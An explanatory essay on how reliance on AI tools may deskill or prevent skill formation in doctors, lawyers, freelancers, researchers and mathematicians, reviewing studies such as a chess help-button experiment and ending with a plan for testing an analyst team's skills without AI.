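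Reasoning about possible causes also guides the rest of the examination. A trainee who thinks that chest pain might come from a blood clot will ask about recent long flights. If AI lists the possible causes only after the trainee has entered the symptoms, the trainee may learn the list but not when to ask about flights, and the tool can't take into account a flight that nobody mentions.

AI can weaken a skill that it can't perform, such as physical examination. A chatbot can't press on a patient's abdomen, but doctors may examine patients less if a tool gives them an answer anyway. Natali and colleagues cite a warning that trainee eye doctors may diagnose from detailed scans without thoroughly examining the patient.

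Doctors may also become reluctant to commit to a diagnosis without AI. This would look like skill loss to a colleague, even if the doctor's private guess was as good as ever. Researchers would have to require doctors to give a diagnosis without AI, and score it, to tell the two apart.

### Legal research and drafting

The argument that AI assistance could deskill lawyers rests almost entirely on how they learn. Suppose a junior lawyer has to find out whether a tenant can leave a lease early because the lift keeps breaking down. The junior reads a dozen old cases and finds that most of the tenants lost, but that the few who won had complained in writing. Nobody had asked about written complaints, but the junior will ask the next client for them and tell the one after that to start writing.

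A junior lawyer who researches a tenant's case by hand reads about other tenants who lost and learns why. An AI tool might state the rule correctly and cite three good cases, which gives the tenant the same advice in less time, but the junior doesn't find out why the other tenants lost. Drafting can teach in a similar way, because a lawyer who writes a clause from scratch has to imagine what could go wrong with it.

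If an AI tool invents a case, the other side can easily expose the mistake by looking the case up. But nothing in a well-written memo shows that an argument was left out, and a lawyer who has read few cases is less likely to notice the omission.

The same AI tool can affect two people in a law office differently. Anthropic estimates that searching for relevant laws and court decisions requires 17.7 years of schooling, although legal secretaries do this task and their job usually requires 12. If AI takes it over, the secretary's job is deskilled because it loses a demanding part. A junior lawyer's job may still require good research, so the risk is never-skilling, where the lawyer relies on the tool and never learns to do the research.

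### Freelancers' production skills

Freelancers build their skills mainly through paid work. In interviews described in *From Producing to Validating*, freelancers said that clients increasingly generate routine work with AI and then hire people to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. A writer hired this way spends the day fixing AI errors and gets little practice deciding what an article should say.

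Even before chatbots, as machine translation improved, agencies moved many translators from translating to "post-editing", which means correcting the machine's draft. Agencies pay less for post-editing than for a fresh translation, even though fixing a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than starting again. Some translators had professional associations that published guidance on rates, but online freelancers mostly lack such associations.

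Post-editing still exercises some skill. A translator who repairs drafts all day may become very good at spotting mistranslations but slower at producing a first draft. The paper predicts that this will trap freelancers, because by the time better AI needs fewer corrections, they will have lost their old craft without learning a new one.

The market evidence is firmer, but it concerns demand for workers rather than loss of skill. The paper cites research in which freelancers in exposed occupations lost contracts and earnings after generative AI arrived. Experienced, top-rated freelancers presumably had the skill, but they did no better than the rest.

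### Writing, reading and analysis in universities

AI puts students, doctoral candidates and senior researchers at risk in different ways. An undergraduate essay is useful mainly for what its author learns, so a student who has AI write it may gain nothing but a grade. The main risk for the student is never-skilling, or not developing a skill in the first place. A senior researcher's paper matters mostly for its results, and the main risk is losing existing skills. A doctoral thesis has to both add to knowledge and train its author, and a doctoral candidate can face both risks, for example by getting rusty at statistics learned years earlier and never learning to choose a research question.

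People often discover what they have not understood when they try to write it down. A student who struggles to connect two paragraphs may find a gap in the argument. If an AI tool writes a smooth transition instead, the student may miss the gap. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) finds that current tools write with near-perfect grammar but often give too much space to trivial points and too little to interesting ones. A senior researcher can spot and fix this, but a student may assume the emphasis is right.

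Literature reviews begin with a search, which AI does quickly. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a study of European jobs, finds attention and search among the cognitive abilities most exposed to recent AI research. Tao used AI to search the literature for the essay, but warns that AI-written mathematics frequently fails to connect a result to earlier work. Doctoral candidates who read a hundred papers themselves learn which findings nobody could replicate and which research groups never cite each other, which they might not think to ask an AI tool about.

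In data analysis, people can most safely give up the calculation. Few researchers could fit a complicated statistical model by hand, and this has not harmed science. It is riskier to stop looking through the data. A student who checks a drug trial row by row may notice that the sickest patients stopped coming, which makes the drug look better than it is. A tool that drops the incomplete rows and correctly analyzes the rest will produce a clean table that supports the wrong conclusion. The consultants studied by Wiles and colleagues show the risk of relying on AI for data analysis, because they could do data science with it but did not keep the ability without it.

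Peer reviewers draw on all of these skills. Tao thinks journals could use AI to filter out papers with poor verification, missing credit or incoherent writing, but does not believe it can replace human referees. AI-generated papers will give volunteer reviewers more work, and tired reviewers have a reason to let AI write their reports. An experienced reviewer who does so still knows what to look for, but a doctoral candidate learning to review would miss a chance to find a flaw without help.

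### Mathematical proof

Mathematics is the clearest academic case because AI can now do the work at the highest level. Tao describes an independent test called First Proof, which gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the problems, expert referees judged at least one solution flawless or in need of only minor revision. Solving a problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars. The systems used models available in May 2026. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that by September AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

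In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, accept that AI can solve major problems across mathematics but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reports their reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Mathematicians value solutions mainly as a means to understanding, and they set students problems partly to develop the abilities that research requires. If nobody works AI's ideas into the rest of mathematics, knowledge could stop passing from one generation to the next.

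Tao's essay describes five stages through which mathematicians come to understand a result. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and textbooks eventually present it in its best form. AI has sped up finding and verifying far more than the other stages, so proofs could accumulate faster than anyone can understand them, including correct proofs that no human can explain.

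Mathematics is unusual among the skills in the table because a computer can check every step of a proof, so an author can produce a correct one without understanding any of it.

#### Explaining a proof on video

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now similarly requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

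The rule makes a lack of understanding harder to hide. It doesn't test, and isn't meant to test, whether the author could have found the proof. An author could still read out a script that AI wrote, so live questions would be a stronger test. Preparing the talk might teach a doctoral candidate a good deal, since it requires working out which steps matter.

#### Learning from finished proofs

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians could similarly work together to interpret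 AI's proofs.

This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will understand the results, but a weaker one to the concern about training. The people who worked through the classification had first learned to prove things themselves, and Nguyen's villagers would need training too.

Mathematicians might learn by studying AI's proofs, and Tao's own education offers some support for this. As a young mathematician, he practiced reading someone else's proofs by struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers. He filled the margins with frustrated notes and gradually came to understand how Bourgain thought.

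But Tao thinks that the roughness of those papers helped. Readers can see from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark where the author had trouble, and so pick up tacit knowledge. AI can polish a proof until the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As one remedy, AI could include its failed attempts, though current tools reveal little about how they reach a solution. Tao would restrict students' use of AI quite tightly, because correct homework is not the goal of their training.

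Senior mathematicians already have the skills that students are trying to learn. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, collects some of their accounts. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks its output independently. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, recommends tracing the AI's sources and rewriting the material in one's own words. These habits keep researchers thinking about the mathematics, but they require researchers to be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

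### Whether judgement survives without execution

Many people expect humans to choose the problems and judge the results while AI does the work in between. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, told The Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians may focus more on setting research directions and judging which ideas matter. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that new tools do not displace the capacity to judge, imagine and understand. That may be true of people who already have this capacity, but it leaves open how others would acquire it.

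The 70 senior leaders BCG surveyed in 2026 were more worried. They rated judgement and decision-making as the skill most at risk, and put problem framing, which they considered the most important to their organisations, at high risk. More than 60% expected deskilling to become a material threat within three to five years, and 53% cited slower development of junior staff. They thought empathy, resilience and leadership were safer. These are opinions from a small group, and BCG sells companies advice on how to use AI.

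Cantarella and colleagues found that greater exposure to AI was associated with little or no rise, and in some cases a fall, in the required level of skills such as decision-making and critical thinking. If employers were already moving people from execution to judgement, these requirements might have risen. However, the pattern was less clear on their benchmark measure, and job surveys may take years to reflect changes in work.

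People can sometimes judge work they have never done. A restaurant critic does not need to be a chef, and a manager who cannot build a forecast can still see that it addresses the wrong question. Doing the work themselves matters more when trying and failing would have led them to change the question.

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a student might guess that it always does. AI can refute this at once, since n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A student who tries to prove the guess may notice something more useful: when n is 41, all three terms are multiples of 41, so the total must be too. The same trick works on many other formulas, and it suggests a better question that the quick answer doesn't raise: can any formula of this kind produce only primes?

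Students and professionals often change the question they are asking as they clean data, read losing cases or trace a bug, so framing and judgement most plausibly depend on these parts of the work. Formatting a reference list or converting units rarely has this effect.

A direct test would compare three groups of students over a year. One would prove theorems, another would study AI's proofs and answer hard questions about them, and the third would only receive the proofs. All the students would then propose research problems, and experts who didn't know which group each student came from would rate the proposals. If the first two groups did equally well, students would need to struggle with proofs but not necessarily find them themselves.

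Today's senior mathematicians choose good problems and catch AI's mistakes, but they all spent years proving theorems before a machine could do it for them. Their example therefore can't show whether people without that practice would develop the same skills.

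## Which skills to protect and what protects them

Calculators made it unnecessary for most people to work out square roots by hand, and hardly anyone misses the skill. Satellite navigation has done much the same for map-reading. Both losses seem worth accepting, because maintaining a skill takes time that people can often spend better. Anyone who wants to protect a skill from AI has to explain why losing it would be worse than losing these.

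### Calculators and satellite navigation

Calculators did less harm in schools than critics feared. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies and separately analyzed tests taken without a calculator. On those tests, students in every grade who had used calculators in class were better at solving problems. Weaker students and average high school students also became better at paper-and-pencil work. Calculators made no difference to other students' skill in basic operations. Ellington had too little data to tell whether the skills lasted or carried over to other work.

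The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* concludes that calculators help if pupils learn mental methods alongside them. For example, a pupil who works out that 4,000 × 300 is 1.2 million before typing in 4271.3 × 289.6 can tell that a display of about 123,000 must be wrong. The evidence supports handing over the calculation while people still learn to estimate the answer, but it doesn't cover people who stop both calculating and estimating.

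The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring but also weaker. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues) pooled 18 studies. People who used navigation devices more tended to know their surroundings less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). Device use had no clear link with the ability to plan and follow a route (+0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.41).

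All five studies based on people's own reports of their GPS use linked it to poorer knowledge of the surroundings, but experiments that gave some people a device had mixed results. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), the three-year study mentioned earlier, found that heavier GPS use did not stem from people feeling they had a poor sense of direction. But only 13 of its 50 drivers returned for the later test. A study described in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) found no link between reliance on GPS and how well people find their way.

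Even if navigation devices weaken people's sense of direction, most drivers can accept the loss, since a wrong turn delays them by only a few minutes. Ambulance drivers have a much better reason to know the streets, because if the device fails, a delay could harm a patient.

### Four reasons to keep a skill

The ambulance driver needs a fallback skill for when the tool fails. This need shrinks as tools become more reliable, and a second system can replace the human fallback if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the tool. The need lasts longest where failure is dangerous and there is no time to wait for a repair. A pilot can't postpone a landing for long, while an investment firm can usually send a report a day late. Greater reliability may also make the skill harder to maintain, as in the engagement model by Singh and colleagues.

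People also need skills to check a tool's work. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students an on-screen calculator that added 15% to some answers. For 1,994 minus 1,942, it showed 60 instead of 52. Only 20 of the 94 students who used it for this problem redid the calculation or entered the right answer, and 8 of 109 did so on a division problem. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to catch the errors. In a later experiment, a reward for good performance raised students' overall accuracy but didn't make them more suspicious of the calculator.

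Machines can take over some of the checking too, as they already have with mathematical proofs. A second AI system may eventually find errors in a forecast better than a tired analyst does. Human checking will probably last longest where the right answer depends on something nobody told the AI, such as a client's plan to retire next year.

Some skills matter because harder ones build on them. The Education Endowment Foundation warns that pupils who can't recall number facts quickly may struggle with harder maths later. This reason for learning a basic skill holds only while people still need the harder one, and it applies mainly to beginners. A senior analyst who learned to judge forecasts by building them may be able to stop building them.

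A skill can also be worth protecting because it matters to the person who has it. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and people still join chess clubs. Better AI doesn't weaken this reason, but the reason gives employers little cause to pay for practice. It may not favour any particular skill either, if Ferdman is right that people can exercise the same capacity in many activities.

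None of these reasons justifies protecting chart-formatting skills at the investment firm. The skill of choosing a forecasting method is much more worth protecting, because analysts need to understand methods to check the AI's forecasts and to deal with unusual funds.

### What employers have tried

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes how large companies adopted generative AI. According to MIT Sloan, Armstrong, Shah and their colleagues at MIT interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. Companies mostly used AI to speed up routine tasks, replace advice from several specialists, or help novices with unfamiliar work. In all three uses, workers did less of the task themselves and supervised more of it.

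The risk to skills depends on how workers use AI. An experienced doctor who reviews AI-written notes already knows what a good note looks like. A worker who asks AI instead of five colleagues may miss what those colleagues would have taught. One financial company worried that its teams were collaborating less. Armstrong and Shah leave open whether the tools help novices build expertise or only let them perform as if they had it.

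Research on AI tools at work found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools reduced the skill needed for a task, while others required as much expertise as before or more. At the drug company BMS, for example, staff combine many specialists' work into applications for drug approval. A novice could do this with help from trusted human experts, but could not rely on an AI tool without being able to tell whether its output was right.

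The interviews record what people at these companies noticed, but nobody tested what workers could do without AI. Armstrong and Shah recommend guardrails that steer workers towards learning, but don't establish which work. Some companies gave staff a general AI tool and let them decide how to use it, which the report calls a "leap of faith".

### Why people ask for too much help

A chess experiment gives good reason to doubt that people will use such freedom well. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had chess-club members train at home for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 players had at least a year's training and about half were 18 or younger. Everyone received automatic tips at important moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for more help, including the best next move.

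Players who could request AI help with a button improved by 30%, while the others improved by 64%, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. A gap remained weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, even though players understood the drawback. One said that using the button "won't win me games against humans later on".

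Skilled players over-used the button too. The button also reduced learning among players who had spent more time on chess before the study, though by less. It did the most harm when players used it on positions that were hard but within their ability. Help with very easy or impossibly hard positions made little difference. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing it made the training less rewarding. Some of the gap in learning may therefore come from having practised less.

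*Research platform overview* describes the automatic tips as alerts, whereas the button could reveal the solution. Players with the button therefore had both more control and stronger help, so the experiment doesn't show that choice itself slowed their learning. A button that gave only alerts might have done little harm. Both groups also improved, so the experiment found slower learning rather than skill loss.

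Other students also have trouble acting on good intentions. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), adolescents who meant to use an AI tutor to learn maths did not reliably use it that way. They often asked for support but rarely checked whether the answer had met their goal. The computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) described cutting down on AI and then returning to it. Shame and guilt made them monitor themselves more closely but did not change their behaviour.

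#### A model of the temptation

Davies (2026), in *Course design in the age of AI*, models a student who can do a task or hand it to AI. Doing the task gives the student a payoff of

πx^η s^(1−η) − x²/2.

Here x is effort, s is skill and π is how much the student values the result. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, measures how much the task depends on effort rather than on knowing which method to use. A student who hands the task to the AI gets π times the value of its output but learns nothing. If the student does the task instead, skill grows in proportion to effort.

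Suppose s and π are both 1. On a task that depends entirely on effort (η = 1), the student's best choice is an effort of 1, which gives a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the AI's output is worth 0.55, the student hands over the task. A teacher can make working attractive again by making the task depend more on choosing a method, but this requires lowering η to about 0.64, which reduces the student's effort to 0.72. If the AI improves to 0.7, η has to fall to about 0.28, and effort falls to 0.48.

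In this version of the model, better AI makes it harder to get a student to practise. Davies also considers AI that makes the student's own effort more productive. Improving this AI helps highly skilled students learn faster, but it slows learning for less skilled students because they are more tempted to hand over the task.

Davies's assumption that a student cares nothing about future skill is too pessimistic for a worker who wants a promotion. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, instead model a researcher who plans ahead but finds self-control difficult. Just having AI available can make the researcher worse off, even if they don't use it, because resisting it takes effort. In some cases, though, AI leads the researcher to acquire more skill.

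### Methods that may protect a skill

Some skills may not need protection. Trattner cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved performance, with no detectable loss or gain in skill afterwards. Most methods for protecting a skill change what the tool offers or when people can use it.

#### Hints before answers

A hint leaves the learner with part of the problem to solve. The guided tutor in the Turkish school avoided the exam losses seen with the ordinary chatbot, but it produced no gain. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that encourages students to ask for specific help with programming problems. The tool improved how much students retained. The groups did not differ in how well students said they regulated their own learning, although some users thought the tool had helped them with this.

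Hints take longer than answers, and they protect little skill if people can get the answer from another chatbot. An alternative is to let people have answers but attach a penalty to each one. Wu and colleagues found that people asked for fewer hints when each carried a larger penalty. When everyone later worked alone, those who had faced the larger penalty were about 25 seconds faster per puzzle than those who had faced a smaller one.

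Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before they see a hint, though the chess experiment didn't test this. In the calculator study by LaCour and colleagues, a four-second delay did not make students more likely to notice wrong answers, so a short wait may not help much unless people use it to think.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An analyst could write down a forecast before opening the AI's draft. This gives the analyst some practice and a figure to compare with the AI's. It takes a few minutes each time, and a busy analyst may type any number to get past the step.

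Trattner compared two groups of people judging health claims. One group saw an AI's verdict first, and the other saw evidence and made their own judgement before seeing the verdict. When both groups later judged new claims, the difference was too uncertain to favour either method. Trattner also cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people performed better on their own after seeing explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative. The form of the AI's explanation may matter as much as the timing of its verdict.

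#### Later access for beginners

Teachers and employers could make beginners start without AI. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a brief version of this with 334 students in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study an economics text, then took a test without AI that paid them for correct answers. While studying, some had only the text, some had an AI tutor throughout, and others got the tutor after reading for ten minutes.

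Students with the tutor throughout scored 8.6% higher than those with only the text, although the researchers had predicted that reading first would work best. Students who had to read before using the tutor scored 3.4% higher than the text-only group, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two tutor groups was borderline (p = 0.066). Students who had waited sent a burst of long prompts as soon as the tutor became available, while the others asked their questions gradually as they read.

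This is good evidence against assuming that a forced wait helps. But the students had no essay or forecast to hand over to the tutor, and a manager can infer little from ten minutes about a trainee's first six months. The students also took the test immediately, so the result doesn't show what they remembered later.

Studies of AI access over longer periods have conflicting results. Davies cites a study by Huntington-Klein that found no effect on high-school students' test scores, and one by Chung and colleagues in which personalised AI tutoring raised scores on exams taken without AI. Trattner cites Strömberg and colleagues, who studied 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that using AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores.

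A firm could let juniors use AI for a task once they can do it alone, rather than after a set amount of time. Juniors would produce less at first. None of these studies tested such a rule.

#### Regular work without AI

Aviation has the best-developed version of this method. In its guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA, the American aviation regulator, says every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand. It says airlines should identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights so that pilots stay proficient. It also encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and to practise with different parts of the automation switched off.

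The FAA based this advice on accidents and incidents in which crews managed the flight path badly. Airlines don't have to follow it. The European regulator, EASA, also recommends a balance between automation and manual skill but doesn't require one.

Guidance alone doesn't ensure that pilots practise. A paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes many pilots as reluctant or unable to practise manual flight. It also quotes a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which first officers on the long-haul A340 had more difficulty flying manually than those on the A320, which mostly flies shorter routes. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings, so less practice may explain the difference, but the two groups could differ in other ways. The study also doesn't show whether the official guidance has improved pilots' flying.

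An analyst could similarly write an occasional real report without AI. The report would take longer and might be worse, so a manager should choose an ordinary fund for it and allow extra time. The analyst should also choose the method and judge the result, since typing out the AI's reasoning by hand would provide little practice.

#### Simulation

Simulation lets people practise on cases that are too rare or dangerous to learn from at work. For example, analysts could use only the information available at the time to forecast the performance of a fund that collapsed in 2008. No client would be at risk, but someone has to prepare and mark the cases, and people may try less hard when nothing is at stake.

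Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers plant random errors in ordinary work and reward workers who catch them. This would give workers practice at checking, but not at producing a forecast. Armstrong and Shah don't report testing the idea, and the calculator study gives some reason to doubt that rewards alone would make people more alert.

#### Feedback on one's own reliance

An AI tool could show workers how often they accept its drafts unchanged. Adding this would take almost no effort, but it may not change much. The chess players already knew they were asking for too much help, and the computing students felt guilty but still went back to AI.

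Feedback on what people can do without AI seems more promising. Workers could get some of this feedback by explaining a finished task in their own words, much as students did in a study by Eleftheriou and colleagues. A firm could go further and change the tool's settings when workers' scores without it fall, so that the remedy doesn't depend on their willpower.

### A plan for one team

Suppose the investment firm is about to give an AI tool to a team of 12 analysts, four of them juniors. The numbers in this plan are starting points that the firm would need to adjust.

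Before the tool arrives, everyone takes the tests below without AI. The firm then gives the tool to six randomly chosen analysts, while the other six wait three months as a comparison group. Once everyone has the tool, each analyst writes one report in eight without it.

| Skill | Test without AI | How often | Result that changes how the team uses the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a forecasting method | Forecast a past case from the raw data | Every three months | If the team average is five points below its starting level twice in a row, the tool gives only hints for this step |
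| Finding mistakes | Review an old AI report with planted errors | Every three months | If the team finds fewer errors than at the start twice in a row, analysts write their own estimate before opening a draft |
| Taking over an unusual fund | Write a full report in a day | Every six months | If more than three analysts can't produce a usable report, the team does unusual funds by hand |
| Learning to forecast, for juniors | Forecast the same past cases as the seniors | Every three months | If a junior hasn't improved after six months, that junior builds each forecast before using AI to review it |
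| Formatting and grammar | None | Never | None |

The two quarterly tests fit into half a day, so all the tests take each analyst about four days a year. A colleague marks the answers without knowing who wrote them. Analysts should take the tests on computers without access to AI tools, because some participants in earlier experiments used AI when they weren't supposed to.

The five-point limit allows for chance variation in scores. If one analyst's score typically moves by about 8 points between tests by chance, the average of 12 analysts will typically move by 8/√12, or about 2.3 points. A five-point fall in the team average therefore probably reflects a real decline, but the same fall for one analyst is only weak evidence of one. An unusually hard case could still lower everyone's score, so half the team should take one case this quarter and another the next, while the other half takes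 the same two cases in the opposite order.

The firm also needs a rule for giving up practice that no longer helps. If scores hold steady for two years, the firm could halve the number of reports analysts write without AI and see whether the scores still hold. If a second AI system finds more of the planted errors than the analysts do in four tests in a row, the firm could let that system take over that part of the checking.
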